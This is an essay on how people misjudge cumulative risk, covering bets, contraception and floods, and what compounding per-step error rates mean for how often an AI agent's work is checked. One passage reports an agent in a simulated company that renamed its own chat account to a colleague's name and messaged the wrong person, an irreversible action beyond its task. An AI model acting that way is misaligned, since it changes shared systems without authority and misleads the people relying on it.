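# Why people misjudge cumulative risk, and what it means for how long an AI agent should work unchecked

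## How repeated small risks add up

Cumulative risk is the probability that a harmful event happens at least once over a series of exposures. Examples are the chance of at least one crash in a lifetime of driving, or of at least one flood in thirty years in the same house. The cumulative risk can be large even when each exposure carries a tiny chance of harm. For about half a century, psychologists have studied how people judge such risks, mostly with bets, contraceptives, seat belts and floods. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or using websites, without a human directing each one.

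Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Arithmetic is the necessary starting point for deciding how many steps it should take before someone checks its work, but it isn't enough to settle the question.

### From one exposure to many

In this section, p is the probability of failure on one exposure and n is the number of exposures. A conjunctive event occurs only if all of its component events occur, as when all hundred steps of a task succeed. A disjunctive event occurs if at least one of its component events occurs, as when at least one of the hundred steps fails. The two probabilities in these examples add up to 1, because either every step succeeds or at least one fails. It is easier to calculate the chance of no failures and subtract it from 1 than to calculate the chance of at least one failure directly, which would mean accounting for every possible number and position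 of failures.

McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Understanding cumulative risk*, use a drug that has a one-in-three chance of harming a person each time he or she takes it. Give it to 27 people. On average 18 come through the first dose unharmed, 12 of those 18 come through the second, and 8 of those 12 come through the third. The chance of no harm in three doses is therefore 8/27, and the chance of harm at least once is 19/27. Each dose multiplies the unharmed group by 2/3, or 1 − p, which gives the general formulas:

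- chance of no failure in n exposures = (1 − p)ⁿ
- chance of at least one failure in n exposures = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Multiplying probabilities like this works only if the exposures are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the others. In this example, people who got through two doses must face the same one-in-three chance at the third.

With independence in place, the chance of at least one failure comes out as follows.

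| Chance of failure per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | practically 100% |

An agent with 99% accuracy per step (the middle row) finishes a ten-step task without error about nine times in ten, but a hundred-step task little more than one time in three. Raising accuracy to 99.9% per step cuts the chance of a failure over 100 steps from 63.4% to 9.5%, though hardly anyone would notice the difference on a single step. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on reliability in business software, uses the same figures to argue that even 99.9% per step is too low for firms that process millions of transactions a year. McCloy and colleagues give a medical example in which two drugs with yearly risks of 1% and 3% look alike, but over ten years the risks grow to 10% and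 26%.

### The np shortcut and the halfway point

Cells on the same diagonal of the table nearly match (9.5% and 9.6%, or 63.2% and 63.4%) because they have the same product np, the average number of failures in the series. When np is small, it also approximates the chance of at least one failure. For example, ten steps with a 1% chance of failure each give an estimate of 10%, close to the true 9.6%.

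Multiplying the number of exposures by the risk of each (np) overestimates the cumulative risk because it counts a series with two failures twice and a series with three failures three times. The error is small when repeat failures are rare. At np = 0.1, the estimate is too high by about a twentieth. But the shortcut gives 50% for ten exposures at 5% each, when the true risk is 40%, and 100% for a hundred exposures at 1% each, when the true risk is 63%. With more exposures, it gives impossible probabilities above 100%. McCloy and colleagues report that in experiments by J. K. Doyle, some participants multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years and gave answers above 100%, while others dropped the method once it reached that point.

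A second rule of thumb gives the number of exposures at which a failure becomes as likely as not. It uses the inequality (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e⁻ⁿᵖ, whose proof *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out for language models. The logarithm of 1 − p is at most −p, because the logarithm curve lies below its tangent. Multiplying both sides by n and exponentiating gives the inequality. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ equal to one half gives np = ln 2, or about 0.69, so **the chance of at least one failure reaches one half at about 0.69/p exposures**. For p = 1% that is 69 steps, a figure that Wang, Wen and colleagues also give in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). For 0.1% it is 693 steps, and for 5% about 14.

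The average step at which a run first fails is easy to confuse with the step by which half of runs have failed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) put the expected failure of a system with a 1% error rate at 100 steps. That is the average, 1/p, where p is the error rate per step, and it is pulled up by a minority of runs that last for several hundred steps. Half of all runs have failed by step 69. Someone who waits until step 100 to check, because they expect one error per hundred steps, will find at least one error in 63% of runs.

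Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made the same point in public. In ITPro's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis says AI isn't a 'silver bullet'*, he puts the odds at "potentially 50/50" after 50 to 100 steps with a 1% error rate. The formula gives a 39% chance of an error at 50 steps and 63% at 100, so he is right. Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors* carries what appears to be the same remark, but with 5,000 steps. That larger figure doesn't look odd until one does the calculation, which puts the chance of an error-free run far below one in a billion billion.

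### When the exposures hang together

The steps of a task are often not independent, and the hazard rate can describe the risk when they aren't. It is the probability of failing at a given step or moment, given no earlier failure. If the steps are independent and equally risky, the hazard rate stays at p, the chance of failure at each step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares this case to radioactive decay. A constant hazard rate gives an agent a half-life, and doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps has a 25% chance of getting through 138.

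In Russian roulette, the hazard can change from one pull to the next. Suppose a revolver has two bullets placed at random in its six chambers, and a player pulls the trigger three times. If the player spins the cylinder before each pull, the hazard is 1/3 every time and the chance of surviving is 8/27, about 30%. If the player spins it only once, each empty click uses up a safe chamber, so the hazard climbs from 2/6 to 2/5 to 2/4 and the chance of surviving is 2/3 × 3/5 × 1/2, or 20%. In both versions, the chance of surviving is the product of the chances of getting past each pull, given survival so far.

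Specialists can get this wrong too. McCloy and colleagues use this game as their example of dependent trials and put the chance of death at 7/15, because 7 of the 15 possible sequences end in death and they treat all 15 as equally likely. But a sequence that ends at the first shot has a probability of 1/3, nine times that of any sequence that runs to a third shot. With a fresh spin before each shot, the chance of death is 19/27, the same as for the drug, because stopping after the first harmful event doesn't change the chance that one occurs.

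Even if the error rate per step, p, stays fixed at 1%, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how errors at different steps are related. In 100 runs of 100 steps each, an agent takes 10,000 steps and makes about 100 errors. If those errors are scattered at random, about 63 of the runs contain at least one. If all 100 fall in a single run, because the agent misread the instructions at the start and got every step wrong, only that run fails, so the cumulative risk is 1%, the same as for a single step. If each run has exactly one error, each at a different step, every run fails.

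For a fixed p, the chance of at least one failure in n exposures is at least p, because the first exposure alone fails that often. It equals p when failures always happen together. The chance is at most np or 1, whichever is smaller, because adding up the separate probabilities counts every failed series at least once. It equals np when no series contains more than one failure. The shortcut np therefore also gives an upper limit that holds whether or not the exposures are independent.

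If all we know is that each of 100 steps carries a 1% risk, the cumulative risk could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Assuming the steps are independent gives 63%, which is a reasonable place to start, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Wang and colleagues add that an agent may also recover from an error, so a wrong step need not mean a failed task.

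### Three different mistakes

A person who misjudges cumulative risk may be making any of three mistakes, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

The most obvious reason people misjudge cumulative risk is bad arithmetic. In one of McCloy and colleagues' problems, an infection strikes 30% of a village every year, and participants estimate how many of 1,000 villagers will escape it for three years. The correct number falls to 700, then 490, then 343. On 19% of trials, participants subtracted the same 300 each year, which leaves 100 people unharmed and greatly overstates the risk. On 14%, they left the number at 700 throughout, which greatly understates it. In both cases, participants recognized that the risk repeated and had the correct yearly rate, so they only needed help with the calculation.

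People can misjudge cumulative risk without miscalculating, because they may never think of the exposures as a series. A driver who asks before each trip whether it is dangerous will correctly answer no thousands of times. Researchers use the term "broad bracketing" for considering many exposures together, such as a lifetime of trips. A supervisor who approves an agent's actions one by one could fall into the same habit as the driver, though this is an inference from the driving example.

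The third mistake is to use the wrong value of p. If the true error rate is 2% and not 1%, the halfway point drops from 69 steps to 35. The true rate is also hard to know. Meyerson and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for language models consist of separate questions with only a few dependent steps each, and that a score of 99% might count as solving one. That score is an average over short questions, so it may be a poor guide to accuracy at step 80 of a long job. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts by assuming constant accuracy per step for simplicity, but finds in its experiments that models' accuracy is not constant. A short trial may not reveal the true rate either, since an agent with a 1% error rate will complete 50 steps without a mistake 60% of the time.

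Even a correct average risk per step can give the wrong failure rate when some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a risk of 0.1% per step and the other half 1.9%. The average is 1%, from which the formula predicts failure in 63% of hundred-step tasks, but the true share is 47%. The hazard rate, which is the risk of failure at the next step among tasks still running, also falls from 1% at the first step to about 0.35% after the hundredth. It falls because most of the riskier tasks have failed by then, although the risk within each task hasn't changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against reading a falling hazard in pooled data as a fact about what happens within a task.

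### Probability is not severity

None of these formulas contains a term for how bad a failure is, though Meyerson and colleagues note that an error in a large process can cause anything from inconvenience to death. So one has to decide what counts as a failure before estimating p.

Suppose an agent slips on 1% of steps, and one slip in a thousand does irreversible damage. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one slip is 63%, and the chance of irreversible damage is about 0.1%. If an ordinary slip costs £5 and an irreversible one costs £1 million, the ordinary slips cost about £5 per run on average and the irreversible ones about £1,000. A supervisor who used the 69-step rule to schedule checks for that agent would be focusing on the ordinary slips, even though the irreversible ones account for nearly all of the expected cost.

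The number of exposures can shrink in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only renaming the account and sending the message changed anything outside the agent, and restoring the agent to an earlier state would have reversed neither. An estimate of the risk of lasting damage in a run like that should count only those two actions.

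## Bets on chains of events

Marbles and spinners are a convenient way to study how people judge a series of events, because the experimenter can calculate the right answer exactly. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of such events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a landmark article on biases in judgement, describe three of the bets:

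- one draw from a bag in which half the marbles are red, which wins if the marble is red (a 50% chance)
- seven draws from a bag in which 90% of the marbles are red, which wins only if all seven are red (48%)
- seven draws from a bag in which 10% of the marbles are red, which wins if at least one is red (52%)

The player puts each marble back before the next draw, so the draws are independent and the formulas for repeated exposures apply (0.9⁷ is about 0.48).

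Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven. Both times they chose the bet that was less likely to win. Assuming they wanted to win, people who bet on seven reds must have thought the chance of it was above 50%, and people who turned down at least one red must have thought the chance of it was below 50%. They therefore overestimated the conjunctive event (seven reds) and underestimated the disjunctive one (at least one red).

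These are the same mistake. In the bag with 10% red marbles, the other 90% are white, so the player loses only by drawing seven whites in a row. The chance of that is 48%, the same as the chance of drawing seven reds in the other game. Anyone who thinks a run of seven is more likely than not will want to bet on the seven reds and avoid betting against the seven whites.

The bets show the direction of the error but reveal little about its size, since choosing the wrong one costs only about 2% of the prize on average. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) summarizes a 1969 experiment by Slovic that compared two gambles with the same overall chance of winning. One depended on a single event, and the other on four events that all had to happen. For example, a single 24% chance is as good as four 70% chances in a row. People were much more willing to play the gamble with four events.

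Fischhoff asked participants, about two-thirds of them probably students, to estimate probabilities instead of placing bets. For each of twelve sets of three spinners, they estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. The true chance was 0.2%, 1.6% or 12.5%, with four sets of each, for an average of 4.8%. The chance of all three can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, but only 22% of participants kept to that limit in every set. Estimates averaged 6.8% among participants who exceeded the limit at most twice and 34.2% among those who exceeded it at least ten times.

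These participants' estimates for single spinners were fairly accurate, so they hadn't misread the spinners. It made no consistent difference whether Fischhoff described the set as a lottery with a $100 prize, had the spinners turn one after another, or replaced them with written percentages. When he asked for the chance that at least one of the twelve sets would come up all black, every group gave a lower answer than its own estimates for the separate sets implied.

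### Starting from one event and adjusting

Tversky and Kahneman explain both errors by anchoring, which means starting from an available number and adjusting it too little. In one demonstration, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students had time for only the first few multiplications and had to guess the rest, and in ascending order those first steps produce a lower number to guess from.

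In Bar-Hillel's bets, people start from the chance of success on one draw. For seven reds in a row, they start at 90% and should come down to 48%. For at least one red in seven draws, they start at 10% and should go up to 52%. If they adjust too little both times, they overestimate the first chance and underestimate the second. The main attraction of the theory is that it explains errors in opposite directions with one process.

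Even slight anchoring can produce the wrong bet. The true figure is 42 percentage points below 90%, and anyone who adjusts by less than about 95% of that distance will still estimate the chance at above 50%. The preference for seven reds is therefore consistent with people hardly adjusting at all or adjusting nearly enough.

If people always adjust by the same share of the distance between the chance of one red and the chance of the whole chain, their error should grow with the length of the chain. Someone who adjusts four-fifths of the way would overestimate the chance of seven reds by 8 points. They would overestimate the chance of twenty reds, which is only 12%, by 16 points.

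Anchoring also predicts that order matters when the events have different probabilities. Fischhoff always showed the least likely spinner first. Participants who mostly kept to the upper limit gave estimates about half as high for sets with very unequal spinners as for sets with three equal ones, though the true chances were the same. Anchoring on the first spinner would produce this difference, but people may instead have paid most attention to the least likely spinner. Because that spinner always came first, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

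### Combining the numbers by the wrong rule

Perhaps people combine the numbers by a rule other than multiplication, rather than adjusting from one of them. The psychologist John Cohen and his colleagues at Manchester were among the first to study this. *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice* (Cohen, Chesnick and Haran, 1971) considered choices that a person must get right at each of several stages, such as the transport for each part of a journey. The paper, reprinted in a 1982 collection, cites 1958 experiments by Cohen and Hansel which suggested that many people add the chances at the different stages. With two stages and a one-in-four chance at each, adding gives one in two, while the correct answer is one in sixteen.

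Averaging is a less extreme mistake. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a model in which people take a weighted average of two probabilities and give more weight to the smaller one:

judged chance of both = β × smaller + (1 − β) × larger

The weight β lies between 0.5 and 1, and Nilsson and colleagues set it at 0.8 based on earlier work. Suppose the chance of drawing a coloured marble is 40% from one box and 65% from another. The model predicts that people will estimate the chance of drawing coloured marbles from both as 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 65%, or 45%. The true chance is 26%.

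The chance that two events both happen is never higher than the chance of the less likely one. The average of their two chances is never lower than that, so averaging leads people to rate both events together as more likely than the less likely event alone. Most of Fischhoff's participants made this error at least once. If people were anchoring instead, they would make it only if they started from the chance of the more likely event and stopped adjusting too early.

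The two theories differ most on long chains. Someone who averaged the chances would ignore the length of the chain. They would put seven 90% chances at 90% and a hundred 99% chances at 99%, although the true chance that all hundred succeed is 37%. This extrapolates from the model of Nilsson and colleagues, who tested only pairs.

There is a reasonable case for averaging probabilities out of habit. It may take less working memory than multiplying two decimals, and it ranks pairs of events quite well, though it overestimates the chance of nearly every pair. The ranking becomes unreliable when chains differ in length. A plan with ten stages at 95% each has a higher average than one with three stages at 90% each, but it succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 73% for the shorter plan.

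Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, propose that when most people judge a pair of events, they use the probability of only one. To judge how likely both events are to happen, they start from the probability of the less likely one and move up or down from it more or less at random. To judge how likely it is that at least one will happen, they start from the probability of the more likely one.

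Fisk and colleagues argue that the probability of the least likely event is a close enough estimate of the chance that all the events happen for everyday purposes, and for some pairs it is. In their example, two boys play football only if both turn up, and one comes 20% of the time and the other 85%. If their absences are unrelated, the chance of a game is 17%, so 20% is a good guess. With seven independent draws at 90% each, the same method gives 90%, but the chance of all seven succeeding is about 48%.

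### Correct reasoning with random errors

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, reject the idea that people use the wrong rule. They argue that people follow probability theory but make random errors on the way. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by going through remembered episodes and counting those in which it happened. For each episode there is a small chance d of getting it wrong, either by counting an event that didn't happen or by missing one that did. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is:

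P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

The two kinds of error cancel out when the true probability is 50%. The average estimate is too high below 50%, because there are more episodes to count by mistake than to miss, and too low above it. With d at 5%, an event with a true chance of 0.2% gets an average estimate of 5.2%. Random error can therefore make people overestimate the chance of a long chain of successes, which tends to be unlikely, and underestimate the chance of at least one failure in a long series, which tends to be likely.

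This explanation fits Bar-Hillel's bets poorly, though. With d at 10%, the average estimates for the three bets would be 48.3%, 50% and 51.7%. The gaps shrink, but the order stays correct. People would often pick the wrong bet because the estimates are so close, but most people shouldn't. Slovic's gambles are even harder to explain this way, since two events with the same true probability should get the same average estimate.

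Moving the errors to the individual draws doesn't help. With d at 5%, a 90% chance of red becomes 86% on average, and multiplying seven of those gives 35%. That is too low, and Bar-Hillel's participants erred in the other direction.

The best evidence for Costello and Watts's model comes from combining four probability estimates. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. The model predicts that people's estimates, combined this way, will also average zero because the biases cancel. In data from two experiments, Costello and Watts found averages very close to zero. They argue that there would be no reason to expect this result if people relied on rules of thumb.

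But averaging can also produce this cancellation. If people give the larger probability a weight of 0.8 when judging "A or B", and the smaller one a weight of 0.8 when judging "A and B", their two answers add up to exactly P(A) + P(B), and the total is again zero. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence against wrong rules than Costello and Watts suggest.

### Practice with the parts, and a memory aid

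Nilsson and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people judge pairs of events better once they know the separate events well. In the first, 29 students in Basel watched forty marbles being drawn from each of five boxes. The share of solid-coloured marbles ranged from 20% to 95%, and the samples matched the true shares exactly. The students then estimated the chances for single draws and for pairs of draws from different boxes. Afterwards, 27 of them repeated the whole procedure. Most of the students had taken a statistics course, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus.

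With more experience, the students got better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones. The correlation between their estimates and the true chances rose from 0.41 to 0.62. But they still overestimated the chances of pairs by an average of 17 percentage points in the second round, down from 18 in the first. For single draws, the average error was only 3 or 4 points. As the averaging model predicts, learning the chances of single draws better did not correct how the students combined them.

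In the second experiment, 41 students saw a hundred marbles from each of four boxes in each of three rounds. For 20 of them, chosen at random, the computer displayed their own estimate for each box while they judged the pairs. The other 21 had to remember their estimates.

| | From memory | Estimates on display |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate for pairs | 20 points | 8 points |
| Correlation with the true chances | 0.38 | 0.71 |
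| Pairs rated above their less likely part | 58% | 41% |

The aid cut the overestimate by more than half, though the difference in the last row of the table was not statistically significant. It helped some students much more than others. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students with the aid rated a pair above the less likely of its two parts in fewer than a tenth of cases, while 6 did so in more than nine-tenths. The averaging model fitted better than multiplication for 18 of the 21 students who worked from memory, but for only 10 of the 20 with the aid. Seeing the numbers seems to have helped some students multiply, while others kept averaging.

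Random error does not easily explain those six students' answers, which were highly consistent from one round to the next, with a correlation of 0.92. Random errors would sometimes push the estimate for a pair above the estimate for its less likely part, but would be unlikely to do so nine times out of ten. Nilsson and colleagues add that in the first experiment, students who gave less consistent answers were no more likely to make this mistake. That is weaker evidence, because a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 29.

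Different theories may be right for different people and different kinds of problem. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) varied whether the events people judged were repeated or unique, whether they were causally linked, and whether people answered in percentages or in chances. Her results suggest that people used different strategies in different situations, and that all of these strategies led to overestimates. If so, a remedy such as displaying the separate probabilities may work for one kind of problem but not for another.

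### From marbles to plans and machines

Most of these experiments gave people the exact odds, or let them learn the odds from a box that never changed, and people had little to gain from accurate answers. Fischhoff's $100 prize was imaginary, and the students in the second Basel experiment could earn at most two Swiss francs per round for their estimates of pairs. Small stakes may not fully explain the errors, since Tversky and Kahneman report that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in another task. Still, someone with a large sum at risk has good reason to calculate the odds instead of guessing.

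Whether people know the exact odds may matter more. Bansal and Rosokha (2016) had people value business projects that had to succeed in two respects. When each chance of success was given as a single figure, people overestimated the chance of succeeding in both, as in the other experiments. When each was given as two possible figures (say, 60% or 80% instead of 70%), they overestimated it much less. People seldom know the exact odds outside the laboratory, so the bias there could be smaller than the marble experiments suggest.

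Nilsson and colleagues also gave their students practice with single boxes but not with pairs. So we can't infer from their results how well someone judges after watching many whole chains succeed or fail, as an experienced project manager has.

Tversky and Kahneman applied the finding to planning. A company developing a new product must complete a series of stages, and if there are seven, each with a 90% chance of success, the plan has the same odds as Bar-Hillel's bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row. They conclude that people will be too optimistic about whether a plan will succeed or finish on time. They argue by analogy and offer no data on real projects. A project might equally run late because its planners combined the chances correctly but were too hopeful about each stage. Applying the finding to people who supervise AI agents also means extrapolating from bets on marbles.

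Tversky and Kahneman expect people to underestimate the risk that a complex system will fail. A nuclear reactor or a human body malfunctions if any essential part fails. With 500 such parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is 39%, so someone who starts from 0.1% has to raise their estimate a great deal.

Backups complicate this because people would tend to overestimate the probability of a conjunctive event, an accident that requires several things to go wrong together. In Fischhoff's nuclear plant example, a valve has an unnoticed fault, an emergency makes the valve necessary, and the backup valve is out of service for maintenance. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the risk of all three would be one in a million, but someone who averaged the three probabilities would put it at 1%.

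A plant can have many such combinations, and an accident needs only one of them. People may then overestimate the chance of each combination but underestimate how quickly those chances add up, as Fischhoff's participants did with their twelve sets of spinners. Which error is larger depends on the plant. The one-in-a-million figure may also be far too low, because careless maintenance could cause both the faulty valve and the missing backup.

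## Estimating contraceptive failure and natural hazards over several years

A woman who reads that a contraceptive fails 5% of users a year, or a homeowner who learns the yearly risk of a flood, has to work out from that figure what the risk is over decades. Unlike someone betting on seven draws from a bag, they aren't told how many years to count.

Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990), in *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, asked people to judge the chance of avoiding pregnancy with different contraceptives. This chance falls over time because each year brings another opportunity for failure. But according to McCloy and colleagues' summary of the experiment, only half of the participants gave estimates that fell consistently. The others gave estimates that stayed constant, rose, or fluctuated. Many of the participants who recognized that the chance falls underestimated how quickly it does.

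Whatever one believes about contraceptives, the chance of avoiding pregnancy can't be higher over ten years than over five, because everyone who avoids it for ten years has also avoided it for the first five.

Participants also failed to notice how a small difference in yearly risk grows over several years. Someone who thinks the yearly figures still apply over that longer period might reasonably choose the less reliable of two contraceptives because it is more convenient.

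J. K. Doyle's *Judging Cumulative Risk* (1997) covered both contraception and natural hazards in four studies. In one problem, a house has a 0.5% chance of being hit by a natural hazard in a year, which Doyle explained as 5 damaged homes out of 1,000. He asked for the chance that the house would escape, or the chance that the hazard would hit it at least once, over periods from one month to fifty years. McCloy and colleagues give the share of participants whose answers did not move steadily in the right direction:

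| | Chance of avoiding harm | Chance of harm at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Contraception | 50% | 28% |
| Natural hazards | 25% | 16% |

More people saw the trend when they judged the chance of harm. One guess is that the words "at least once" prompted them to think of repeated occasions. Another is that people did worse on contraception because they think of a method's reliability as a fixed property of the product.

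Almost nobody calculated correctly. Two of the participants whose estimates of the chance of avoiding harm fell steadily used the right method, and none of those judging the chance of at least one hit or pregnancy did. Most people still followed some rule rather than guessing, so it is possible to work out what estimates each rule produces.

### Turning one year into fifty

With a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of escaping for fifty years is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%, so the chance of at least one hit is 22%. Here is what the common shortcuts give instead:

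| Method | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the yearly figure | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Add a fixed amount each year (here 0.2 points) | 0.5% + 49 × 0.2% | 10.3% |
| Multiply by the number of years | 50 × 0.5% | 25% |
| Correct method | 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ | 22.2% |

People who judged the chance of escaping used the same methods in reverse. Some stayed at 99.5%, some subtracted a fixed amount for each year, and some multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years and subtracted the result from 100% to get 75%.

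Adding a fixed amount each year can produce an error in either direction. If the amount is the yearly risk, the method is the same as multiplying that risk by the number of years. McCloy and colleagues report that when Doyle's participants subtracted a fixed amount, their estimates of the chance of escaping fell too fast. In this example, an estimate falls too fast only if the amount subtracted is more than about 0.44 points a year. A smaller amount makes it fall too slowly, which is the error Shaklee and Fischhoff found.

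Of the other two methods, keeping the yearly figure gives about a forty-fourth of the true risk, while multiplying gives an answer only about an eighth too high. This difference makes averages misleading. Suppose one person in eight keeps the yearly figure and the other seven multiply. Their average answer is 21.9%, slightly below the true 22.2%. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that people underestimate the risk, although seven out of eight overestimated it.

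So only some people underestimate cumulative risk. *Narrative visualizations*, a 2025 paper on ways to present accumulating risks, suggests that the underestimate in earlier research may be an average of some guesses that were far too low and others that were slightly too high. Research on floods has found two such groups. The pattern also appears in *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* (2023), in which thousands of people guessed the risk of exposure at events of different sizes. That risk grows with the number of guests much as a flood risk grows with the number of years. The guesses averaged only 2.5 points too low, but a slight majority of people underestimated the risk and many overestimated it.

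Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years eventually gives impossible answers above 100%. At 0.5% a year, that doesn't happen until after 200 years, so a homeowner who uses this method won't see an impossible answer that would show it is faulty.

People who keep the yearly figure can also overestimate risk. Some of Doyle's participants gave the one-year figure of 0.5% for every period, including a single month. The true risk for one month is about 0.04%, so their answer was twelve times too high.

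### When the wrong answers would be right

The correct answer of 22% assumes that the years are independent. If they aren't, the risk can lie anywhere between the yearly figure of 0.5% and the multiplied figure of 25%. After fifty years, flooding will have damaged only five of Doyle's thousand homes if the same five beside the river flood every year, but 250 if five homes flood each year and none floods twice. If the years are independent, the total is about 222.

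Doyle's problem, as McCloy and colleagues quote it, doesn't mention independence, so a participant could picture the same homes flooding repeatedly without contradicting it. But the problem refers to "homes like yours", which suggests that all thousand are about equally exposed. The one-month answers are even harder to defend, because for the risk to be 0.5% over both one month and fifty years, the hazard would have to hit the same five homes every month.

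The multiplied answer also requires the odd assumption that five homes flood for the first time every year. As fewer unflooded homes remain, the yearly risk for each would have to rise from 5 in 1,000 to 5 in 755 by the fiftieth year, and nothing in the problem suggests this. Some of Doyle's participants gave answers above 100%, which no pattern of floods could justify. They had probably overlooked that the same house can flood twice.

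People who kept the yearly figure may have been answering a different question, about the risk in a single year. If the years are independent, a house that has escaped flooding for 39 years still has a 0.5% risk in the fortieth. *Zeno at the Steering Wheel* (2009) makes this point about car crashes, where "nothing accumulates" from one moment to the next. The larger number is the chance of at least one flood over the whole period, looking ahead from the start. Doyle asked about whole periods, so 0.5% was still the wrong answer, but a person could give it and still understand how floods work.

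There are better reasons to doubt the formula for contraception. Couples differ in fertility and in how carefully they use a method, so applying the formula to the average failure rate overstates the cumulative risk, as it did for the agent with tasks of unequal risk. If the yearly failure rate is 2% for half of couples and 18% for the other half, 52% will have had at least one pregnancy after ten years, compared with 65% if every couple had a 10% risk. McCloy and colleagues add that the risk depends on how often a woman has sex, that a pregnancy suspends it for a while, and that it may change over time with hormonal methods. So it is reasonable to expect the risk to grow more slowly than the formula predicts, but the ten-year risk in this example is still about five times the average one-year risk.

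Women also draw conclusions about their own fertility from experience. *I Should Be Pregnant So Many Times by Now* (Ela, 2017) reviews research which found that young adults overestimate the risk of pregnancy from having unprotected sex once and underestimate the risk from having it repeatedly. The first error could lead to the second. Suppose a woman believes that the chance of pregnancy is 30% each time, when it is really 3%. If she has unprotected sex ten times, her estimate implies only a 3% chance that she won't become pregnant. When she doesn't, she may conclude that she is infertile, although 74% of women with a true risk of 3% each time would have had the same experience.

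Ela used a survey of young women in a Michigan county to study how experience changes estimates of pregnancy risk. About every twelve weeks, the women estimated the chance of pregnancy from having unprotected sex "once or twice" and from having it about once a week for a year. The analysis included 756 women and 3,666 intervals between estimates. Women who had used contraception inconsistently or not at all during an interval, and had not become pregnant, then gave estimates for regular unprotected sex that were more than 10 percentage points lower than those of women who had used contraception consistently.

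Women who already thought the risk was low may have taken less care, which could explain some of that gap. But their estimates also fell during the interval, as one would expect if they were learning from not getting pregnant. Learning from this is reasonable, though a few months without a pregnancy are weak evidence of infertility. A person who starts with the wrong risk for one occasion can also misjudge the risk over many occasions, even if they combine the risks correctly.

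### Counting the people who are still unharmed

McCloy and colleagues thought that people could calculate cumulative risk if the questions directed them to the right group at each stage. In their first experiment, 37 people at Trinity College Dublin, 30 of them undergraduates, worked through three problems about a contraceptive, a toxic fruit and an eye infection. The risk was 10%, 20% or 30% per year, or per portion for the fruit. Participants had pen and paper but no calculator, and there was no time limit.

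Every participant started with 1,000 people and estimated how many would be unharmed after one, two and three years or portions. The wording of the later questions varied. In the ordinary version of the infection problem, participants estimated how many of the original villagers would avoid infection over both of the first two years. In the other version, they estimated how many of those who had escaped in the first year would also escape in the second. The correct answer is 490 out of 700 for the second year and 343 out of 490 for the third. Finally, everyone estimated how many of the 1,000 would escape altogether and how many would fall ill at least once.

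McCloy and colleagues also varied how they stated the risk. Some participants read that it was 30%, and others that 30 out of every 100 people fell ill. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage had found in 1995 that such frequencies helped people solve another kind of probability problem, in which they had to judge what a positive medical test meant. With random assignment to four groups of nine or ten, the average numbers of correct answers out of 24 were:

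| | Risk as a percentage | Risk as a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about those still unharmed | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Questions about all 1,000 people | 16.7 | 14.2 |

People who followed the unharmed group scored 22.0 overall, against 15.4 for the others. These scores include the intermediate steps, so the final answers are a better test of whether people had grasped the cumulative risk. People who followed the unharmed group correctly gave the number harmed at least once on an average of 2.1 of the three problems, compared with 1.1 for the others. The questions also changed the methods people used. Of the 19 people who followed the unharmed group, 17 used the correct method on at least two problems, compared with 7 of the other 18.

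Giving people frequencies instead of percentages made no reliable difference. Those who read frequencies averaged 18.3, and those who read percentages averaged 19.3. This was a weak test because the groups were small and everyone had to answer in numbers of people, so participants who read "30%" had to turn it into a frequency anyway.

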